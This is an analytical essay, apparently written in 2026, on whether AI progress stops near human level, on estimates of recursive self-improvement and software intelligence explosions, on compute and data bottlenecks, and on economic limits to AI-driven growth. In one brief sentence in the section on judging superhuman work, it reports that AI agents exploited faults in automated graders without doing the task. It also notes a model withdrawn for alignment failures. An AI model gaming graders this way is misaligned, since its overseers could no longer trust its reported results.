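Narayanan's position depends on warnings that come early enough and that outsiders can see. In the future Cotra fears, the clearest warnings would appear inside AI companies, as staff handed more and more decisions to AI. Narayanan said evidence of this would substantially change his views, and he strongly supported making companies reveal it.

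## Does AI progress stop near human level?

The four views make different assumptions about how far AI will improve once it matches people. Physics limits any intelligence, but no known limit lies near the human level. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that our species reached human-level intelligence and did not go straight on to become far more intelligent, which suggests a stopping place near that level. People usually explain this by the limits of biological hardware. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, whereas engineers can give an AI more chips, run it faster and copy it.

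If AI progress stalls near human level, the most likely reason is that AI depends on people. It learns mostly from what people have written, and people judge its work. Progress could slow when AI has learned most of what people know, or when people can no longer tell which of two systems is better.

### How AI passed human level in narrow tasks

In chess, which has the longest record, AI progress did not slow down at human level. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner scores about 800, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about beginner level, though the evidence is thin. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902. Programs had taken 49 years to cross the human range, gaining about 43 points a year. By July 2020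 the best program had reached 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since Rybka.

If the ratings of programs and people are comparable, the 2020 program led the best human by 676 points. The Elo formula gives it an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−676/400)) ≈ 0.98

or about 98 points from 100 games, counting a draw as half a point.

Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the top, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), though the change seemed much more sudden. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes programs going from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the greatest players within six months. AlphaGo beat the world's highest-ranked player in May 2017, and by October DeepMind had a version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

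AI can't outperform people by much at a task where the best people already play almost perfectly, and English draughts appears to be one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* reports that a program drew six games with the world champion in 1994, before he withdrew because of illness. In 2007 researchers worked out how either side can always secure a draw from the starting position, so no program can do better than that against a perfect opponent. The champion's six draws suggest that the best people were already close to this limit.

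The table also includes playing a video game, from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and recognizing objects in photographs, from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

| Task | Time to cross the human range | Further progress by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 49 years | 14 years, with no known ceiling |
| Draughts | about 38 years | 13 years, ending in perfect play |
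| Go | more than 30 years | at least 3 years |
| StarCraft | about 21 years, to high professional level | about 2 years |
| Recognising objects | 3 years, from an untrained to a trained person | 5 years |

These cases bear on an old argument about how quickly AI will surpass us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has argued that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, and that AI might cross it very fast because human brains are nearly identical. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* responds that crossing the human range has usually taken decades. It also doubts that the similarity of human brains tells us much about how hard the range is to cross. Harmful mutations make some people less able than others, but breaking a random part of a machine doesn't show how hard it would be to design a better one. The two sides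 disagree about speed, but neither expects AI to stop within the human range.

The case studies refute the idea that a machine cannot surpass the people who made it. Object recognition also shows that AI can learn from human examples and still beat a trained person, perhaps because the examples pool the knowledge of many people. But most of the cases are board games, and AI Impacts warns that general intelligence may behave differently. A game's rules determine the result at any skill level, so a program can keep learning by playing against itself long after it has surpassed every human teacher, but nobody has a comparable score for general ability.

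### Four routes beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues' four routes differ in how much they need individual AI systems to become cleverer.

**Scaling** means using more computing power, more data and larger models. So far, performance has improved fairly predictably with scaling. But more computing power achieves little if a system spends it on blind search. Even strong chess engines examine only a small fraction of possible games and rely on selecting promising moves. Letting today's models think for longer also stops helping fairly soon. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect continued progress to require new ideas as well as more computing power.

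**New paradigms** could supply those ideas. Researchers are already trying to give current models longer memory, the ability to keep learning after release, and better decision-making in changing situations. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current approach will not reach AGI without such additions. A more radical change might involve a new architecture, or hardware that works more like neurons. Nobody can forecast such a change, so neither side of the debate can rely on it.

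Even if no AI ever became cleverer than a capable person, groups of AIs could still improve. A company could run millions of copies of one system and divide a large problem among them, as a research institute does with its staff. The copies could exchange information very quickly, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee.

But copies of one model may share the same blind spots. If 101 independent advisers each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, compared with only 60% if the advisers are identical copies that always make the same mistakes. In today's AI groups, the specialists are often one general model with different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question which problems such groups can solve better than their members.

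**Recursive self-improvement** can work through code, data or organisation. AI can write better software or design better chips for its successors. It can also produce proofs, tools and worked examples for later systems to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go by learning from its own games while its basic design stayed the same. Finally, AI systems can divide up work and use the time they save to specialise further. Genewein and colleagues compare this with human society, where Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. The speed of self-improvement would depend partly on how quickly research gets harder.

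### What could block those routes

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions, each with something that could counter it.

| Friction | How it could stop progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good training text, perhaps later this decade | Simulations, practice and data made by AI |
| Resources | Money, chips or energy cannot keep up with demand | Income from AI and more efficient systems |
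| Neural paradigm | Large neural networks turn out not to be enough | Additions to current methods, or new ones |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | AI systems that do research |
| Abstraction barrier | AI cannot form concepts that people have not already formed | Learning from direct contact with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability above human level | Tests made by AI, or open-ended goals |
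| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or companies hold AI back after accidents or a public backlash | Competition between countries and companies |

Most of these frictions could stop AI progress at any level, so they don't make it likely to stop at human level in particular. There is no reason an electricity shortage would begin just when AI matches the median adult. Governments might limit AI well before that point or long after it. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, regardless of its general ability.

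The shortage of training data has more to do with people, who wrote most of the text models learn from. Models can write text too, but training successive generations on unfiltered output can make them worse. It works better if a model makes many attempts and its developers keep only the good ones, but they need a reliable way to recognise a good attempt, which is easy in chess and hard in political advice.

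Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI would stall at exactly human level only if several frictions proved impossible to overcome. They think it more likely that AI will either level off before AGI or move fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of superintelligence. They have low confidence in this, and they don't rule out a much faster change through recursive self-improvement. Their argument depends heavily on large groups of AGIs being much more capable than a single AGI. If groups are little better, a limit on individual systems would matter far more.

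### The abstraction barrier

The abstraction barrier could stop AI progress near human level in particular. Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's co-authors, proposed that AI trained mainly on human work may be unable to go beyond the concepts already in it. For example, people formed the concept of force by watching and handling things, trying out explanations and dropping those that failed. They then expressed it in words and symbols. A model learns the concept from those words and symbols, so it never has to form it as people did.

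Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Isaac Newton. It would know the astronomy of the time better than any scholar. Yet they think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, today's rising test scores may mainly show AI mastering what people already understand, and AI may not surpass human reasoning as quickly as it caught up.

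No person could have made that leap either, which weakens the thought experiment. Between 1687, when Newton published his laws, and 1915, when Einstein completed general relativity, many people built instruments, made measurements and developed new mathematics. A model with only the old texts would have none of this work, so its failure wouldn't show that it lacked an ability people have. A fairer test would be to give the model what Newton knew and see whether it found Newton's laws.

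Hassabis has suggested a test along these lines, which Genewein and colleagues quote. The test is whether an AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025 he said that AI clearly could not, and that something was still missing. Nearly every physicist of Einstein's time would have failed this test, so an AI could fail it and still be a better scientist than almost anyone.

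Lerchner goes further than the thought experiment and argues that computation alone can never discover new basic concepts, because only a being with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. Someone who rejects this claim could still suspect that current training teaches AI to recombine ideas, not to form new ones. If so, researchers might remove the barrier by letting AI learn from cameras, instruments and its own experiments. New ideas would then arrive no faster than experiments could test them, which would slow progress but not stop it at human level.

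Go offers a partial counterexample. The October 2017 version of AlphaGo learned only by playing itself rather than from human games, though people had still given it the board, the rules and the aim. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of possibilities and creating a new space. They think that AI has mostly combined and explored so far, and that superintelligence may require the ability to create new spaces, as physicists did with quantum theory.

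Forming a new idea isn't enough, because most new ideas are wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses a statistical method that I. J. Good developed from work by Alan Turing. The method estimates how much a sample has missed by counting the things that appear in it only once. If 200 of 1,000 observations are of facts that appear once, the next observation has about a 20% chance of revealing a fact the sample lacks. Discoveries have to come from this missing part, but when a model guesses at what its data leave out, it can also produce hallucinations, false statements that sound plausible. The paper argues that discoveries can't be fully separated from hallucinations even among the most promising conjectures. If so, a model that could guess new truths would still need some way to check them.

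### Models that know only the past

Researchers have built models that could make such thought experiments more practical. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on 260 billion tokens (pieces of text) from books, newspapers, patents, scientific journals and other sources published before 1930. A current model told to pretend it is 1930 can still draw on information about later events, so the developers trained Talkie from scratch. They also avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages, because such tools can insert present-day facts into old text.

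Even careful developers have to check whether modern text has leaked into their training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes tests of TypewriterLM and similar models on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A model that can recall an event from after its cut-off date was probably trained on some modern text.

The choice of discovery matters too. Hassabis's test wouldn't work for Talkie, because people were writing about general relativity long before 1930. TypewriterLM is a better candidate, since its cut-off is two years before Einstein finished the theory. One could instead test whether Talkie can infer the existence of the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932. But Ernest Rutherford had suggested such a particle in 1920, so the idea may already be in Talkie's training data.

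If Talkie failed, the result would be hard to interpret, because a larger model might succeed. Talkie's training text is less than a tenth the size of the three-trillion-token collections that Genewein and colleagues mention. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would have far less to learn from, so nobody can run the original thought experiment as described. A success would be more informative, as long as the researchers had ruled out leaks and had not steered the model towards the answer.

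### Judging work beyond human ability

The other way people could limit AI progress is by judging it. Developers improve their systems by measuring them, and many tests compare a model's answers with those of human experts. Once two models both match the experts, such a test can't show which is better. Experts can sometimes judge work they could not have done themselves, but this takes time, and developers may need millions of judgements to train a model. Automated graders are faster, but AI agents have sometimes exploited faults in these graders instead of doing the task.

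Genewein and colleagues suggest several ways to test superhuman systems. AI systems could compete against each other, as chess engines do. One system could set problems for another, or developers could measure progress on an open-ended goal such as scientific discovery. Competition gives quick results but may reward a narrow skill. Scientific discovery requires broader ability, but discoveries are rare and may take years to confirm.

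AI's work can also be checked against real-world results. Doctors can observe whether a drug helps patients even if they don't understand why it works. Such results remain informative after AI passes human level, so the evaluation problem is more likely to slow AI progress than to stop it. It should slow progress most in subjects where people disagree about what counts as success, or where success takes decades to observe.

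### Mathematics and open-ended research in 2026

If so, we should expect AI to pass people sooner in mathematics than in open-ended research, and the evidence from 2026 fits this. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch released the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch said the test could no longer measure progress. AI did not stop at the level of an ordinary mathematician. But the people who set these problems already know the answers, so the scores can't show whether AI would find ideas that nobody has had.

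New theorems are better evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a computer language that lets software check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even when a Lean proof is correct, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript's title claims and decide whether the result matters.

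Genewein and colleagues also mention a recent proof that, with a suitable outside force, a solution to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. Systems from Anthropic and OpenAI have also produced what the paper calls candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic problems must grow exponentially with their size. If these hold up, AI will have overturned an assumption on which many other results depend. It would be hard to dismiss that as repeating what people already knew, though an AI could do it using existing concepts.

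AI did worse when researchers gave it less clearly defined work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further attempt at one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. This is early evidence from only two projects, and newer models have since appeared. It suggests that the ability to build and run experiments doesn't guarantee good research. It doesn't show that AI can't form new concepts, since most human research doesn't produce new concepts either.

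### What would show that AI can form new concepts

The strongest evidence that AI can form concepts of its own would come from a model with a strict training cut-off date and access to raw measurements from that period. The model would have to introduce a quantity or principle absent from its training text and use it to predict new measurements better than existing theories. The concept should also help with problems other than the one that led to it, as energy does across physics and chemistry. Difficult proofs and rejected papers don't settle the question, because a mathematician may solve a famous problem by combining known methods in an unexpected way, and a bad paper may contain a new idea.

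To test for an abstraction barrier, researchers would need to give human scientists the same evidence as the models, or choose past discoveries that several people made independently. If large models kept failing to make discoveries that many ordinary scientists had made, the barrier would look real, but failing only at Einstein's discoveries would be little evidence that AI progress stops at human level.

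A current model could also pass the test without any cut-off, by proposing a concept that nobody has used before and that later experiments support. In mathematics, one sign would be people using an AI's definitions in their own work because those definitions make other problems easier. Waiting for that sign would take longer than checking a proof, so AI might be forming useful concepts for years before anyone was sure.

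AI could go far beyond human level in many fields before this question is settled. According to Genewein and colleagues, most past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms came from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. An AI that could only recombine human ideas might still find many more such improvements, and millions of copies could search for them at once.

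## Can automated research outrun the growing difficulty of discovery?

Millions of AI copies would find the easy improvements first, and later ones would take more work, as they have for human researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied a range of industries, products and firms, and found that in all of them research effort was rising steeply while each researcher's progress was falling. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density. When the paper was written, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

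Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, calls the word "harder" odd. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, an increase of more than 30 million times. The latest doubling added more density than all the earlier ones combined, so it is hardly surprising that it took more people.

Both sides accept that research effort rose, but the comment suggests it is more useful to compare the extra effort with what it achieved. Effort increased 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 25 times, or roughly six times for each doubling of effort. Chip research became much harder, but additional effort still produced large gains, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't settle whether AI research could speed itself up.

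### How feedback could speed research up

Economists define the returns to research, or *r*, as the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. For AI software, efficiency means the useful work a company gets from a given amount of computing power.

Suppose AI does all of a company's research and the company buys no more chips. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, so they do twice as much research each month. But the next doubling also needs more research. Total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) each time, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the change in the time each doubling takes:

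2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8.5 months | 6 months | speeds up |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | keeps a constant pace |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | slows down |

With *r* = 2, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 41 months in total. With *r* = 0.5, efficiency keeps rising, but only by the same amount each year.

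Progress accelerates slowly when *r* is just above the threshold of 1. If *r* is 1.07, the second doubling of software efficiency takes about 11.5 months, and the pace of progress doubles only after about 15 doublings. That would take around 11 years, by which time the software would be more than 30,000 times as efficient. Someone watching the first few years could easily mistake this for steady exponential growth.

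The model simplifies a great deal. It starts when AI does all the research, so it doesn't cover the years when people and AI share the work. It treats a large number of mediocre researchers as equal to a smaller number of excellent ones. It assumes that research needs only thinking, that companies can use each improvement at once, and that *r* never changes. It leaves out the chips that companies keep buying, which would speed up progress. It also covers only AI research, and other fields have their own bottlenecks.

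A low *r* wouldn't rule out rapid progress either, since MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade of accelerated discovery doesn't need a feedback loop.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software becomes about 2.51 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.36-fold. This gives

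*r* = ln 2.51 / ln 2.36 ≈ 1.07

Other estimates fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025) built on that work in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for several kinds of AI. The table also includes an earlier estimate by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho for computer chess.

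| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of *r* | Range | Second doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds | none given | 1 to 4 | 7.1 to 12 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 8.7 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 10.4 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 10.7 months |
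| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 11.5 months |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 13.8 months |

These numbers are less precise than they look. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data on both research effort and results are very imperfect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a modern system. If we keep Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the lowest estimate gives an *r* of about 0.5, which means progress would fizzle out, and the highest gives about 2.7, which means it would explode.

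### How far software could improve

Even if *r* is well above 1, software efficiency may reach a limit. Suppose *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Software then becomes a thousand times as efficient in about 40 months, and another thousandfold improvement takes only about five more weeks. The height of the limit would therefore have little effect on when the explosion ended, even though it would greatly affect how efficient the software became.

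Davidson and Houlden estimated the ceiling by asking various people how software could become more efficient than the brain and by how much, then having others review the answers. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of its authors called these estimates especially speculative. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than their simulations assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

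With that caveat, Forethought's summary of *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance of software alone producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of it producing more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes the effect of more computing power.

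*r* could also fall gradually as researchers exhaust their current methods. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this case and finds that self-improvement can be strong for a while and then die away. A new kind of algorithm could restart it. This would produce several bursts of progress separated by slower periods, which fits the view that AGI is the first of several transformations better than the view that it leads to a single runaway explosion.

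Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. In the simple model, it requires *r* to stay above 1 through every doubling, but the historical estimates cover only past doublings.

### The research that AI cannot yet do

Tadepalli objects to how the simple model counts researchers. If only the total amount of work mattered, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In his own model, acceleration sustains itself only if efficiency improves quickly enough and the share of research that only people can do shrinks quickly enough.

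Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and people concentrate on the other 10%. If more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, research can go at most ten times as fast as it did with people alone, however many AI copies a company runs. Tadepalli's central assumption allows some substitution between tasks, which raises the limit to about 370 times. Progress can keep accelerating only if the human share of tasks keeps falling, but on this model an intelligence explosion could begin before that share reaches zero.

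Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share of the work is shrinking from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. If people were doing 10% of the work, one doubling would cut that to 4% and another to 1.6%. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power.

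On Tadepalli's central figures, the human share is shrinking more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency is improving barely fast enough. He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both rates were fast enough for an explosion in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

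His optimism about the human share depends on tasks differing mainly in length. But some of the work hardest to automate may be quick, such as deciding which of five experiments is worth running. An AI with a very long time horizon could still be poor at this, and then the human share might stop shrinking at a few per cent.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches very quickly, but is then of little use until someone builds a taller one. Early success at improving algorithms may therefore be weak evidence of how long the success will last.

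Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues show how this could lead to a short spurt of progress. Suppose training a model has two necessary steps, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computing needed for that step, training would still take half as much computing power as before. Other improvements are also close to their limits. For example, a program that uses chips at 50% of their maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

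Cunningham and colleagues also think an acceleration is more likely in tasks whose results computers can check, such as mathematics and software, than in AI ability generally. AI could then quickly get better at optimising its own code while improving slowly at most other work. That would be a kind of explosion, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to superintelligence.

### Whether research would run short of computing power

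Automated researchers need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. If they can make up for running fewer experiments by designing each one more carefully, a fixed supply of chips may not hold them back much. Otherwise, adding more automated researchers will soon achieve very little.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how easily computing can substitute for human thought. They looked at how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted their spending from people to computing between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. When computing became 1% cheaper relative to labour, the companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee, which suggests that computing and human thought can readily replace each other.

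But AI models grew enormously over the same period, and so did the cost of testing an idea on a model close to the largest size. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of large experiments a company could afford, instead of the raw amount of computing power. This time they found no sign that thinking could replace experiments. Under this second analysis, a company that doubled its researchers without running more large experiments would gain nothing.

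The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions, and Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which is right. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used 90% of its research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. The two sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, Whitfill and Wu's second result could be badly wrong.

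In response to the bottleneck argument, Eth and Davidson say that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past and could continue to do so. This helps less if experiments have to be run at close to the scale of the latest model. A better algorithm reduces the compute needed for a given experiment, but it also lets the company build a more capable model with the same chips, and the next idea then has to work on that model.

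The dispute therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, that is a one-off gain. For further gains of this kind, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting full-scale results from small tests.

There is some evidence that small-scale tests can mislead researchers. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, algorithms have improved by about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, so some improvements seem to help only at large scale. If companies stopped adding computing power, those gains would run out. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers were building large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they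 might look for and find different methods.

Training data could run short too. In a paper listed in Forethought's *Our research*, Davidson examines whether data shortages could stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, and concludes that they would probably only slow it down.

Time is harder to replace, because training a new system takes months and the system can't help build the next one until it is ready. In Burtsev's example, each improvement leads to another twice as large in the next generation of systems, and a generation takes six months. The effect then grows at most fourfold a year, no matter how much research the company does. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord finds that growth can head towards infinity only if the time between generations falls rapidly towards zero, although growth can be faster than exponential without this. In the earlier example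 with *r* = 2, the doubling times could therefore keep shrinking only if developers kept finding ways to train and release new systems faster.

Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips, though. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power and data, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a 2026 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek that combines these loops. Loops too weak to sustain an acceleration separately can sustain one together. If the software loop returned 0.7 units of progress for each unit put in and the economic loops returned 0.4, the total would be 1.1, which is just enough to sustain an acceleration.

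The economic loops are slower because people have to build factories, power stations and data centres. Opposition can delay construction further. In the first three months of 2026, local protests led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

AI companies published much more about automated research in 2026 than before, but nearly all of the figures are self-reported. Anthropic sorted its work on model development into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't check how it classified particular tasks.

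Cunningham and colleagues gather other figures from the companies, including several from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In one comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used for coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) discusses shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

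These figures leave little doubt that AI now does a lot of the work in these companies, but they are weaker evidence that research is going much faster. Someone can write eight times as much code without finding eight times as many improvements, and a rise in spending shows only that researchers think the agents are worth the money. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, projects would finish only about 1.35 times as fast.

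Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A one-point rise takes roughly 15% more effective compute. They assume that *r* is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. A company therefore needs about 15% more research effort to gain each new point through better algorithms alone. The feedback sustains itself only if each point makes the company's research at least 15% more productive.

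Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At 15% a point, research productivity would have risen about ninefold between the two. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which comes to

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. People's tasks are also just one part of research, so making people faster speeds up the whole by less. On these numbers, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

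The 9% is weaker evidence than it seems that the effect of each point is below the threshold, because it is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful help to engineers to doing much of their coding. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each point would have brought a 19% gain, well above the threshold. The threshold also depends on *r*. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models lowers it to about 8%, which even the 9% average exceeds. Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect of each point has probably been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

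METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which shares two co-authors with the earlier paper, re-examines the possible bottlenecks. It finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters have been more doubtful. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8%. Both groups answered before most of the developments that companies reported in 2026.

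Measurements inside one company could also miss part of the feedback. Burtsev points out that AI companies learn from each other, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools. Suppose there are two laboratories, and an improvement at either one leads to further progress 0.6 times as large there and 0.5 times as large at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration by itself, but across both, each round of progress would be 1.1 times as large as the last.

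The change also might not be obvious when it happens. Just above the threshold, improvements build on each other so slowly that the result looks like ordinary progress, while a company that buys many more chips may speed up sharply without any self-sustaining feedback. Burtsev therefore wants researchers to measure the feedback directly instead of watching for benchmark scores to rise faster.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could do this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing how much each team achieved. This would be expensive with human researchers, but varying the number of AI researchers would cost less. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

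## Do faster discoveries become faster change in the world?

An AI company could double the pace of its research without changing much outside the company. People would still have to test new drugs on patients, build factories for new products and learn to use those products, and these steps might take as long as they do now. Economists call such slow steps weak links. Many economists expect weak links to spread the effects of AI over decades, while critics of this view expect AI and robots to remove the weak links much sooner.

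### Why the slowest tasks matter most

Suppose a team developing a new alloy spends 80 days on calculation and then 20 days heating samples in a furnace. If AI makes the calculation instantaneous but the heating takes as long as before, the team will finish in 20 days instead of 100, which is five times as fast. Better calculation couldn't speed up the work any further, however capable the AI. In general, eliminating a share *a* of the original time multiplies the speed by 1 / (1 − *a*).

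| Share of the original time that disappears | How many times faster the work goes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | no limit from these tasks |

Automating the last few tasks brings the largest gains. Raising the automated share from 50% to 51% makes the team about 2% faster, but raising it from 98% to 99% doubles the team's speed. If AI could replace the heating too, perhaps with an accurate simulation, no task on the original list would hold the team back, though it might then have to wait for deliveries of metal.

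Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this idea to a whole economy. In their model, an unlimited supply of one thing can't make up for a shortage of another. When machines take over a task, its product becomes cheap and makes up a smaller share of spending, as has happened with farming. The economy comes to consist mostly of things that machines still do badly, and these set the pace of growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In the model, growth could stay steady forever if machines took over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People would do a smaller and smaller share of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income.

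In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet came into use. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He also suggests that growth might have slowed without these earlier inventions, and that AI may only keep it at 2% for a while longer.

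Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. If those tasks make up a share *s* of GDP, total output rises by a factor of

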